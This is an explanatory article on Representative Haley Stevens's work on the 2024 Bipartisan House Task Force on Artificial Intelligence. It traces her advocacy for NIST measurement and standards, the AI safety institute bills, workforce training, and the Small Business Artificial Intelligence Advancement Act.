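# Haley Stevens and the House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

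## How the task force worked and why Stevens was on it

Haley Stevens is a Democrat who has represented a Michigan district in the US House of Representatives since January 2019. In 2024 she was one of 24 members of the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary group that House leaders set up to advise Congress on AI policy. The group published its only report on 17 December 2024 and then ended its work. Stevens is now leaving the House, having lost the Democratic primary for a US Senate seat in Michigan in August 2026 and later endorsed the Republican candidate, according to *Haley Stevens faces push for removal from House Dem caucus* (Solender, 2026).

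### Creation and working method

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Each appointed twelve members, so neither party could outvote the other. In an ordinary committee, the majority party takes more of the seats. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the group, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, was co-chair. The group was to explore how the United States could keep its lead in AI innovation and to consider "guardrails that may be appropriate" against current and emerging threats (Office of the Speaker, 2024).

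The White House and the Senate had taken up AI before the House formed its task force. President Biden had signed a broad executive order the previous October that included new standards for security and safety testing, according to Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*. In the Senate, a bipartisan group under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had held closed-door forums in the autumn of 2023 with industry, labour, privacy advocates and academics, and was writing its own policy framework. Many of the House task force's members already knew the subject. DLA Piper's law firm briefing, *US House of Representatives launches AI task force*, names Obernolte, Lieu, Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer among those who also belonged to the House's AI caucus, an informal group of members interested in the technology.

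The task force could advise Congress but could not pass laws or send bills to the House floor. Bills go through the standing committees, which guard their jurisdictions. Johnson and Jeffries tried to get around this by picking members from the committees that would later have to act, and by telling the task force to consult those committees as it wrote. By its own count, the task force had members from twenty committees and heard from more than one hundred experts. It consulted business leaders, government officials, technical experts, academics and legal scholars, according to the Computing Research Association's notice *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024).

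Some members also gathered evidence on their own. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, sent health-care organisations a request for information, which *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives as an example of how the group sought outside views. The task force's report lists its members in the first appendix and their events in the second.

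### Stevens's committee post and career

Johnson described the 24 members as having AI expertise and representing the relevant committees. Jeffries described the 12 he chose in much the same terms. He did not explain any individual choice, but he probably chose Stevens because she met both criteria.

Her committee post was probably the main reason she was on the task force. In February 2024 she was ranking member of the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology. The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party, who leads for the minority at hearings but does not control the agenda. The full committee covers federal research outside defence and oversees two agencies that are important to AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the research at American universities, as well as science education. The National Institute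 of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements and technical standards, most of them voluntary. Its influence comes from developing ways to measure things, such as the reliability of an AI system, that companies and other agencies are willing to adopt, because it does not regulate companies.

Stevens had already worked on AI through the subcommittee, which she chaired while the Democrats held the House. In September 2022 she led a hearing on the harmful effects of AI systems and on what universities, government and industry were doing to manage them (Stevens, 2022, *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on Managing the Risks*). At another hearing on AI risk, in October 2023, Stevens (2023) said she had helped to pass legislation on deepfakes and had worked to put provisions on trustworthy AI into the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022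 law that funds American chip-making and research. She also had her own bill on research into technologies that protect privacy.

Two subcommittees held that second hearing jointly. Obernolte and Valerie Foushee led it for one, and Mike Collins and Stevens for the other. Four months later, three of the four were on the task force, with Obernolte as chair, so Stevens had already worked with its leader on AI.

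She had previously worked in manufacturing policy. In 2009, while in her twenties, she was chief of staff of the Treasury task force that worked on the federal rescue of General Motors and Chrysler. Her office's *Haley's Bio* credits that rescue with saving more than 200,000 Michigan jobs. She also helped set up the White House Office of Manufacturing Policy under President Obama. In 2014 she joined a digital manufacturing institute in Chicago and became its director of workforce development and manufacturing engagement, according to a profile in the trade magazine Plant Services.

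Stevens also has a personal tie to NIST. At a January 2026 hearing, she thanked the agency's staff "as a former NIST employee" and called it the "little agency that could" (Stevens, 2026, *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan*). Her House biography does not list the job, so the claim rests on her own statement.

Stevens also represents most of urban Oakland County, north of Detroit, in the middle of the American car industry. Her district is the wealthiest in Michigan, but carmakers and their suppliers are major employers in the region. Her other standing committee is Education and Workforce, which deals with schools, job training and labour standards, according to *Haley Stevens*, Legisletter's profile page on her committee work. She also sits on the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Many members could speak for research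 or for factories, but fewer had a post and a working history that covered both.

### Her statement on appointment

Stevens, Valerie Foushee and Suzanne Bonamici were the three Democrats from the Science Committee on the task force, and they issued statements together on 21 February 2024. Stevens called responsible development of AI a "long-term challenge" and the task force a critical step towards getting it right (Office of Valerie Foushee, *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce*, 2024). The benefits she named for Michigan were faster development of autonomous vehicles and breakthroughs in scientific research. She said the aim was to "minimize the downsides and maximize the good" of the technology.

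Two weeks before the statement on her appointment, Stevens had used almost the same words at a hearing on AI and scientific discovery. In *Ranking Members Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on the Promise of AI*, she applied them to the Science Committee's long history of AI legislation. The witnesses she welcomed included the dean of engineering and computer science at Oakland University, which is in her district.

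Stevens described the gains from AI in specific terms but its downsides only generally, while her colleagues were more specific about harm. Foushee listed bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation among the risks that Congress had to address. Bonamici mentioned robocalls that use deepfakes, and the effects of AI on jobs and energy use. A few sentences in a press release are limited evidence of Stevens's views, particularly since she had held a hearing on AI's harms in 2022. Still, the emphasis fits the rest of her record, in which AI appears first as something for American laboratories and factories to build and use well.

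### The form of the report

The task force delivered its report ten months after its creation, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so any action would fall to the next Congress. Kudrin and colleagues describe the report as a starting point for AI policy there. It has more than 250 pages and fifteen chapters. Some chapters cover a sector of the economy, such as agriculture, health care or financial services, and others cover a problem that affects many sectors, such as data privacy, intellectual property or the energy that data centres use. Three chapters are close to Stevens's work: research, development and standards; education and workforce; and small business.

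The members set out 66 key findings. The main text has 89 recommendations, the total that Iyer and Hendrix (2024) quote in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, but the co-chairs' letter at the front gives 85, the total that Kudrin and colleagues use. Either total is consistent with the "more than 150 findings and recommendations" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). The difference is not substantive, though it can confuse anyone calculating what share of the proposals Congress took up.

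ASME's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*, a summary from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, lists the seven principles that frame the chapters. The first is to ask what is new about an issue. Fraud was already illegal before voice cloning, for instance, so Congress should check whether existing law covers a harm before it writes a new one. The members also wanted Congress to promote innovation, protect people against AI's risks and harms, have the government itself use AI responsibly, and keep humans at the centre of policy. Few people would object to these principles, but the other two, on sectoral regulation and an incremental approach, involve real choices.

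Sectoral regulation means leaving AI rules to the agencies that already oversee each field. The Food and Drug Administration would keep evaluating AI in medical devices, bank regulators would deal with AI in lending, and Congress would not create a single AI regulator. The task force's main reason was that an agency with expertise in a field can judge a system in the setting where people use it, and the same technique may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. This only works if the agencies understand AI, so the members recommended that they have the knowledge and resources to deal with AI risks in their fields. The approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which don't belong to any single sector.

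The task force took an incremental approach because AI was changing quickly. Its members thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to settle AI policy in one early law, a point Fox News used in the headline *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. They preferred narrow steps that later Congresses could revise as they learned more. Lieu explained on the day the report was published that "we don't know what we don't know". He also called the report "only the first step" in a statement printed in Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*.

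Several chapters show what this meant in practice. The members described ways Congress could make federal law override state AI laws, but whether it should was already contested, and they recommended a study. They made no legislative proposals on AI and copyright because so many cases were still before the courts. Developers of open models publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can run them. The members did not find that restrictions on these models were justified at the time, but they left open the possibility of restricting them later.

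This was probably partly prudence and partly a way for 24 people to avoid a fight. In February the Speaker's office had promised "bipartisan policy proposals" alongside the principles and recommendations, but the December announcement mentioned only principles and recommendations. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) points out that the report endorsed no specific bill. Kudrin and colleagues nonetheless judge that the report went further than the roadmap Schumer's group had published in May 2024, which critics had faulted for lacking specific calls to action.

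### One member and a consensus text

It is unclear how much of this was Stevens's work, because the task force did not attribute any finding or recommendation to an individual. The official announcement of the report includes statements from Johnson, Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu, but Stevens appears only in the list of members. Her place on the task force, her committee post and her public positions before and after are on record, but no comparable record shows which passages she proposed or opposed, or what she gave up to reach agreement.

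A signature on the task force's report isn't enough to establish a member's own views, even for a co-chair. Before the task force existed, Lieu had called for a dedicated federal agency to regulate AI, as Law360 noted when he became co-chair. Ten months later he signed the report, which recommended sectoral regulation instead. He may have changed his mind or accepted a compromise.

The same caution applies where the report agrees with Stevens. She had long supported NIST and federal research funding, but so had others on the task force. Foushee, Bonamici and Obernolte sat on the Science Committee with her, and Stevens (2025) praised Obernolte's "wonderful leadership" of the task force at a hearing the following April. A recommendation in favour of NIST could have come from any of these four members, from an outside expert, or from the staff Lieu thanked for working on the text.

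## Research, testing and technical standards

Stevens had argued for a larger NIST role in AI well before she joined the task force. She set out most of her case in opening statements at Science Committee hearings in September 2022, October 2023 and February 2024. At the October 2023 hearing, she said it is "very hard to regulate what you can't measure". She wanted measurement to come first, with technical standards built on it, and left open what rules might follow.

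### Her argument

Stevens opened her 2022 remarks with the harms of AI. Researchers had found that AI systems used in credit and housing decisions could be biased against already disadvantaged communities. In her prepared statement, she blamed "ill-conceived or untested applications" for "great harm". Her spoken remarks were milder, saying that such applications had "on occasion caused damage", according to the transcript in the House Science Committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2023). In both versions, she wanted to encourage developers to think harder about what they released, and to create tools, methods and standards for checking that products were safe, accurate and free of harmful bias.

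A year later, Stevens (2023) said in *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* that "context is critical", because a financial system carries different risks from a chatbot. If she is right, a single safety test for all AI systems won't be much use, and someone has to work out what can go wrong in each kind of use and how to measure it. She thought this work was at an early stage, and she wanted NIST to do much of it by developing technical standards, better tests, and risk profiles for particular sectors and uses. She added that agencies and companies were short of people who could manage these risks.

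Her claim is strongest for rules that set a threshold. For instance, a regulator can't enforce a limit on how far a lending system's error rates differ between groups without a reliable way to measure the difference. But the law can regulate some things that nobody measures well, since courts hold manufacturers to a duty of care without any numerical measure of carefulness. None of her three statements proposed a threshold rule or any other legal duty on developers.

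In February 2024, in *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on the Promise of AI*, Stevens (2024) pointed to scientists who already used AI to analyse data in cosmology, engineering biology and neurology. She argued that local colleges could train many more people to use AI well, but that they needed computing power, data and teaching tools. She saw the National AI Research Resource, then a new pilot, as a way to get these to institutions across the country.

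Stevens also wanted AI testing to be scientifically sound, even if that made it slow to develop. In December 2023 she and five other members of the Science Committee, including Obernolte and Foushee, signed a letter to NIST's director about the AI Safety Institute, a new NIST body that was going to fund outside research on AI safety. The letter complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed even about definitions, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. The members asked NIST to award its grants openly and on scientific merit. They also warned that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, and that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right". Anyone who wants reliable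 tests before regulation therefore has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023, before that year's hearing. Congress had ordered the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which originated in the Science Committee. NIST began work in July 2021 and held several workshops to collect comments from industry, as Randy Feenstra, the senior Republican on Stevens's subcommittee, described at the 2022 hearing.

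The framework divides the work into four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that wants to use AI to assess loan applications, for example, would map the risks by setting out what the system is for, whom it affects and how it could fail. It would then measure those risks, perhaps by comparing error rates for different groups of applicants. To manage them, it would decide which risks matter most and what to do about them, which could include changing the system, limiting its use or abandoning it. Governing applies throughout and requires the bank to decide who is responsible and who can stop the project.

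Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, each organisation decides how much risk to accept, within existing legal requirements. This makes the framework usable in very different organisations, but two banks could follow it and reach different decisions about the same system. A profile reduces such differences by applying the general method to one sector or type of use, which is why Stevens asked NIST for an update on its profiles.

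Stevens wanted major AI companies to adopt the framework as a "baseline", and she asked how NIST planned to promote it in government and business. Because the framework is voluntary, it reduces risk only where organisations choose to use it. Wide adoption would also give companies, customers and agencies a common vocabulary for comparing systems, though a company can adopt the vocabulary without changing much else.

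### What the task force recommended

In their chapter on research, development and standards, the task force's members similarly recommended that Congress support fundamental AI research at American universities and help move the results to market. They also backed partnerships between government and industry, infrastructure and data for researchers, and continued work on international standards, according to CRA. They recommended that Congress keep monitoring AI's effects on different industries.

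All of this is close to what Stevens had been asking for. The recommendation on infrastructure and data addresses the shortage she described in February 2024. The members set no target for research spending, whereas the Senate group had called in its roadmap for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. Stevens named no overall figure in her three hearing statements either, but by the time the report came out she had argued publicly that one NIST programme needed more money.

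There is broad agreement on testing. In a comment that Iyer and Hendrix collected, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for safety rules, welcomed the report's support for more investment in standards, evaluations and research. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is much warier of regulation, also approved of this part of the report but emphasised that industry should lead the testing, whereas Stevens had put NIST at the centre. Chilson's and Stevens's positions are compatible, since NIST usually develops standards with companies, but they differ over who should take the initiative.

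The members took a more definite position on international standards. They credited American success to a "bottom-up, rules-based, multistakeholder process in which technical merit wins the day", as quoted in the American National Standards Institute's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024). In this process, companies, researchers and other interested parties negotiate voluntary standards, and government takes part without dictating the result. The members warned that federal policies that departed from it could damage national interests. The institute coordinates the private standards system, so it had good reason to highlight the passage.

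Stevens shared the aim of American leadership, but she was worried about too little federal funding rather than the bad federal policy the members had warned about. At a committee meeting in September 2024, she warned that the setting of international standards could shift abroad if the United States did not invest enough.

### Her privacy research bill

When the task force reported, three bills already before Congress would have put parts of this programme into law. Stevens had a different role in each.

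Stevens was the lead sponsor of the Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act, with Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican. Privacy-enhancing technologies let people use data while exposing less about the individuals in it. Some use cryptography to do calculations on data without revealing it. Others generate synthetic data, which are artificial records that keep the useful patterns of the real ones. A hospital might use such methods to let outside researchers train a diagnostic system without handing over its patients' records.

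Under the bill, NSF would fund research on these methods, including how to defeat them and how much usefulness the data loses when they protect privacy. NIST would work with companies and universities on voluntary standards, and the White House science office would coordinate the agencies and report to Congress within three years. Stevens told the House that the technology was "still really immature", according to the Congressional Record's *Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act* (2024). In the same speech she overstated the bill's reach by saying it would help federal agencies to "regulate our artificial intelligence". The bill provides for research, training, coordination and voluntary standards, but gives no agency new power to regulate AI.

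The House passed an earlier version of the bill, also by Stevens, by 401 votes to 19 in May 2022, MeriTalk reported. It passed the new version by 354 to 36 in April 2024. The Senate sent the new bill to its commerce committee the next day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act*, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Shared computing for researchers

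Stevens had a much smaller part in the CREATE AI Act, which would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced it with the other leaders of the House AI caucus. NSF was already running the pilot, but the bill would authorise the agency to build a full-scale programme to give researchers and students computing power, data and software they couldn't afford themselves.

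When the Science Committee considered the bill on 11 September 2024, Obernolte said that training a recent version of ChatGPT had cost more than $100 million and that the next generation of leading models might cost over $1 billion each. No university could pay that, and he feared that advanced research would move entirely into companies, where outsiders can't easily check it. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, and Stevens did not speak in the debate, according to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024). Her February statement shows that she supported the research resource, but she was not one of the bill's leaders.

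Obernolte sponsored the version that the committee approved 29 to 0 in June 2026. The House Science Committee lists two amendments to it, one by Obernolte and one by Foushee.

### From safety institute to security centre

Stevens was more involved with the AI Safety Institute. Two days after House leaders announced the task force, her office published a letter that she and Obernolte had led, asking the House Appropriations Committee for an additional $10 million to set up the institute. According to her office's *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), NIST would use the money to hire specialists in evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and to support a joint research centre and the institute's consortium of outside organisations. Congress later provided $10 million for that year.

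Congress had still not established the institute in law, so a later administration could easily change or close it. Obernolte and Lieu introduced H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024, which would have established it at NIST as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, to develop benchmarks and voluntary standards for advanced AI. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, supported the bill but thought that renaming the existing institute would cause needless confusion at home and abroad.

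Stevens offered two amendments when the committee took up the bill. The first added privacy and confidentiality to the centre's main areas of work. She argued that "AI legislation is privacy legislation" because AI depends on data as much as on algorithms and computing power, and no amount of testing would make up for bad data. Lofgren supported the amendment because some generative AI systems leak sensitive information. The committee adopted it by voice vote.

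The second amendment concerned the $10 million a year that the bill authorised for the centre. This limited what Congress could spend but did not provide the funds. Stevens called the amount too low. According to Hendrix, she said that Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, replied that $10 million was "more than enough" for the time being and twice what NIST had spent that year on all its AI work. He said that removing the limit would amount to a "blank check". Stevens withdrew the amendment so as not to disrupt the committee's agenda, and the bill went forward with the $10 million limit. She had asked for the same amount seven months earlier, but that was to start the institute, and the new bill gave it a long list of duties.

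H.R. 9497 did not become law. The Trump administration later replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, which would establish the center in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists Foushee, but not Stevens, among the bill's original sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week after its introduction, and Stevens offered none of the amendments on the committee's list.

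The purpose changed along with the name. The 2026 bill's official title drops the 2024 title's reference to evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the centre would measure risks to national and economic security in particular. Developers could volunteer their systems for tests, some classified, of whether the systems might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The centre would also compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries.

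The centre would still help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary testing standards and study reliability as well as security. But bias in lending and housing, the example Stevens gave in 2022, fits poorly with a centre that concentrates on systems with security implications. The 2026 text also has no equivalent of her privacy amendment, although it lists data leakage among the threats the centre should address.

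The dispute over funding resumed with H.R. 9363, which would authorise $20 million a year. This time Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment to authorise $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The new Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured an increase, which puts both men closer to Stevens's 2024 position than to Lucas's. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, no more than it gave the institute in 2024.

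### Whether measurement is enough

NIST's AI standards are voluntary unless another rule makes them binding. Several groups objected to the task force's report on similar grounds. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, told Iyer and Hendrix that acting sector by sector after harm occurs would leave serious gaps. She wanted transparency requirements and safety measures early in development, and compared the delay to Congress's failure to act on social media. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the members had described many harms but offered few meaningful policies to address them.

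Others were more positive but still wanted binding rules. Willmary Escoto of the digital rights group Access Now welcomed the work on standards and asked for mandatory impact assessments before companies deploy AI, backed by real enforcement. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called for regular testing and a ban on biased AI.

The usual reply is that rules written too early would rest on weak tests. Chilson thought current evaluations often relied more on "vibes" than on verifiable results. If so, a law requiring developers to pass them could give a bad product official approval. Business groups also liked the report's restraint. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a witness at Stevens's 2022 hearing, praised its "sector-specific, risk-based approach" in the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024).

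This reply is persuasive against a ban on biased systems, which does need a sound test of bias. It is weak against a duty to publish how a company trained and tested a model, because that duty doesn't depend on perfect tests and could help researchers improve them. Much of what Fazlullah and Escoto wanted was this kind of disclosure, so poor measurement is not a good reason to reject it.

Supporters of voluntary standards also disagree about what should come next. At the September 2024 meeting, Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, promised that guidelines under his AI bill would have "no force of law behind them". Lofgren supported the bill but thought that some regulation might eventually be necessary and that NIST's work should inform it. Stevens's statement that testing is critical "to enable governance" puts her nearer to Lofgren. Members with either view can vote for a standards bill, which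 probably helps explain why such bills pass the committee so easily.

H.R. 9363 would give the centre no regulatory power. It would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a developer's related activities with information the developer gave the centre. There is a sensible reason for this restriction, as companies may refuse voluntary tests if the results can be used against them. Regulators could still use the centre's published test methods, but they would have to get information about each company some other way.

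## Workforce training and help for small manufacturers

In October 2023, Stevens raised the shortage of people who can apply tests and standards. At a hearing on robotics in April 2026, she raised the problem of how factory workers fare when their employers bring in new machines. The task force's members made many recommendations on training, but far fewer on job loss or workers' say over new technology.

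### People who can judge AI risks

At the 2023 hearing, Stevens said that federal agencies, regulators and most private organisations deploying AI lacked staff who could understand AI risks and respond to them. She asked Congress not to overlook workers with these skills while it focused on the AI workforce in general.

Stevens had reason to treat building an AI system and judging one separately, because they take different skills. An engineer who can build a model that predicts loan defaults may know nothing about lending law or how a loan officer will use the score. Whoever checks the model needs some knowledge of both, and enough statistics to tell whether the vendor's test results are meaningful.

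Sectoral regulation worsens the shortage, because each agency needs its own specialists and must compete for them with companies that can pay more. The task force found that AI roles and skills were poorly defined across the federal workforce. It favoured skills-based hiring, in which employers give more weight to what applicants can do and less to their degrees.

The task force's chapter on education and workforce is mostly about a larger group of people. The members wanted Congress to invest in science and AI education in schools, train teachers, open more routes into AI jobs and support partnerships between universities, industry and government. These are sensible ways to increase the number of people who understand AI, but a twelve-year-old who started learning about AI at school in 2025 won't be ready to audit a lending system for a regulator until well into the 2030s.

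Two recommendations in the chapter are closer to what Stevens had asked for. The members wanted a fuller picture of the existing AI workforce, and standard descriptions of AI jobs and the skills each one requires. If employers agree on what an AI risk specialist does, a college can design a course for the job and an agency can write a sensible advertisement for it, though the agency still needs the money to fill the post.

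The Workforce for AI Trust Act best fits Stevens's 2023 request, though Zoe Lofgren and Frank Lucas lead the bill rather than Stevens. In an opening statement published by the House Science Committee, Lucas said the 2024 version, H.R. 9215, would use existing programmes at NSF and NIST to develop a workforce with a broad range of skills and backgrounds. The bill came back as H.R. 9334, one of ten AI bills on the committee's agenda in June 2026. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026) called it "my bill" and named Lucas as its cosponsor.

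### Robots in the car plants

In *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on Robotics*, Stevens (2026) used the car industry as her example of automation done well. General Motors had industrial robots in its plants as early as 1961, she said, and over the following decades the United Auto Workers union negotiated policies on robots that protected workers, improved safety and raised wages. She wanted workers to have "a seat at the table" again as AI-powered robots arrive, and wanted Congress to ensure that the technology would "enhance rather than replace jobs".

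Stevens gave no figures for any of these effects. Bargaining plausibly helped, since a union contract can settle who gets retrained, how much notice workers receive and whether someone replaced by a robot can transfer to another job. But a contract protects current workers much better than it protects people the plant never hires, so wages and safety can improve while the number of jobs falls.

The example also depends on the workers having a union. American labour law generally requires unionised employers to bargain at least over the effects of automation on their unionised workers. Most private-sector workers have no union, so their employers have no such duty. Stevens did not explain how these workers would get a say, or name a bill that would give them one.

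She spent more of the statement on the danger of automating too little. Citing the International Federation of Robotics, she said that China now leads the world in making, using and exporting industrial robots. Many American manufacturers, and even leading university laboratories, depend on Chinese suppliers. She added that 98% of American manufacturers are small or medium-sized and often lack the money and expertise to adopt robots. In her view, tariffs were making this worse by raising their costs. She expected cheap robots and components from abroad to displace American manufacturers and jobs if nothing changed.

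These two worries conflict, because a supplier that doesn't automate may lose its contracts to one that does, but if it automates it may need fewer people for the same work. A plant can avoid the problem if its robots help it win enough new orders to keep everyone employed. That depends largely on demand for its products, which neither a union contract nor a training programme can guarantee.

The task force recommended that Congress monitor how AI adoption interacts with labour laws and worker protections. This could reveal gaps in them, for instance where an employer uses software to set shifts or assess performance. The task force also recommended evaluating existing workforce development programmes, which could show whether retraining helps people find new work. But it did not recommend a new right to bargain over AI, or payments for people who lose their jobs to it.

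This was probably a concession to reach agreement, since Republicans and Democrats disagree sharply about unions, while almost everyone in Congress supports training. Stevens made her robotics statement sixteen months after the report came out and did not mention the task force in it, so the statement does not show that she had asked for more and lost.

### A bill to help small businesses use AI

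The report more closely matches Stevens's concern about small manufacturers. In the chapter on small business, the members found that small firms may not know enough about adopting AI, may lack the capital and technical resources for it, and can struggle with the cost of complying with AI rules. They recommended that Congress help with all three problems. The Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act deals mainly with the lack of knowledge about adopting AI.

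Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, sponsors the bill, and Stevens co-leads it. Collins was not on the task force. He and Stevens first introduced the bill about five months before the report appeared, so the bill can't have originated in the report.

The *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* would direct NIST to develop or identify AI resources for small businesses and distribute them. These could include technical standards, benchmarks, best practices and step-by-step procedures. Under the version the House passed, the resources must be usable by a wide range of small businesses, help them recognise suitable uses of AI, and include case studies from businesses of different sizes and types. They must also follow international voluntary standards where they apply and refer readers to existing guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework.

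The House added NIST's privacy and cybersecurity frameworks to that list of references. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (2025), as Collins and Stevens introduced it, does not include them. The addition fits Stevens's long interest in privacy, but neither text shows who asked for it.

Use of the guidance would be voluntary, as is normal for NIST. This suits the bill's purpose, since its supporters want to encourage small firms to use AI and new obligations might put them off. In September 2024, Lucas said that all nine AI bills before the committee "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". As with the AI Risk Management Framework, though, the most careless firms are probably the least likely to use the guidance.

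The material must also be "technology-neutral", so NIST should not build it around one product or technique. A government agency has good reason not to steer millions of customers towards one vendor, and advice about a single product would soon be out of date. *H.R. 3679, the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*, a summary of the bill by the House Science Committee Republicans, also gives the term a practical meaning: firms should be able to follow the advice with technology that is readily accessible and suitable for them. The guidance therefore should not assume that a company has its own data scientists.

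However, neutral advice for everyone is likely to be rather general. According to the same summary, the United States has 34.8 million small businesses, which employ about 59 million people. They include hairdressers and metal-stamping plants, and even a manufacturer with several hundred employees can legally qualify. The case studies may therefore be the most useful part of the material, if NIST includes some from factories.

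NIST would have to review the resources within two years of the bill becoming law, and at least every two years after that. The director would update them only as he or she "considers appropriate", which is weaker than the duty to update them described in Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *House Passes Rep. Stevens' Bipartisan Bill to Help Small Businesses* (2026). The bill sets no separate deadline for the first edition.

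AI can change a lot in two years. In the House debate, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said that the technology was moving from simple automation to agents that can deal with customers, handle sensitive data and make decisions. Advice written for simple automation could miss the main risks of agents. NIST could revise its guidance sooner than the two-year maximum, but it would need the staff to do so.

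NIST would report to Congress once, after four years. The report would list the resources, describe how much businesses had used them, pass on feedback from the businesses that received them and the organisations that distributed them, and recommend further action. The bill would not require NIST to find out whether the firms became more productive or what happened to their workers.

### What it could do for a car-parts supplier

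An imaginary company near Detroit has 60 employees and makes metal brackets for carmakers. Its workers inspect the brackets by eye. A salesman offers the owner a camera system that uses AI to find cracks, and says it catches 95% of faulty parts.

Good guidance would teach the owner to ask how many sound parts the system rejects. Suppose the plant makes 10,000 brackets a day, 100 of them are cracked, and the system catches 95 of the cracked ones. If it also rejects 2% of the 9,900 sound brackets, it will reject 198 good parts, about twice the number of cracked ones it catches. The system might still be worth buying if a worker can quickly recheck the rejects, but the owner can't tell that from the salesman's figure.

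After reading a case study from a similar plant, the owner could decide to run a trial on the company's own brackets, under its own lighting, before signing a contract. The cybersecurity material could prompt the owner to find out where the camera images go and who can see them, particularly if a carmaker considers a part's design confidential. The guidance would draw on international standards, so it might also help the company answer questions from customers abroad.

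The owner would still have to pay for the cameras and for an engineer to connect them to an old production line. NIST would not recommend a brand. The guidance also would not determine what happens to the inspectors, who might move to checking the rejects or lose their jobs. Stevens had said small manufacturers lack both "the finances and expertise" for new technology, and the bill helps only with expertise.

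The bill would have NIST work with the Small Business Administration, the federal agency that supports small firms, and distribute the guidance through that agency's partner organisations, which serve businesses of every kind. It gives no specific role to the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, NIST's own programme of centres that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. The Trump administration has tried to end that programme. An adviser from one of its centres could visit the plant and look at the production line, which might help this company more than a good document would.

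### From H.R. 9197 to H.R. 3679

Collins and Stevens introduced the first version, H.R. 9197, on 30 July 2024, according to AGORA's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (2024). The Science Committee approved it that September, along with the eight other AI bills on its agenda. The bill went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended.

They tried again on 3 June 2025 with H.R. 3679. The committee approved it 35 to 0 eight days later, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 3679* (2026), but the full House did not vote on it for more than eight months. Three more Democrats joined Stevens as cosponsors but no other Republican joined Collins, though this seems to have made little difference to the bill's support.

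The House took up the bill on 23 February 2026 under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Leaders generally use it for bills that few members oppose. The Congressional Record's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (2026) shows that Collins, Subramanyam and Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, spoke in favour and nobody spoke against. Stevens did not speak, but Babin and Subramanyam thanked her and Collins for their work. The House passed the bill by voice vote, so there is no count or list of how members voted.

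The bill passed easily in part because it would cost little and require little. It authorises no specific sum, and NIST would have to act only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the agency could lawfully do nothing if Congress provided no money. Stevens's office cited as a precedent NIST's Small Business Cybersecurity Corner, an existing collection of advice for small firms, which suggests that the agency could manage the work. The work would still compete with NIST's other AI duties for staff.

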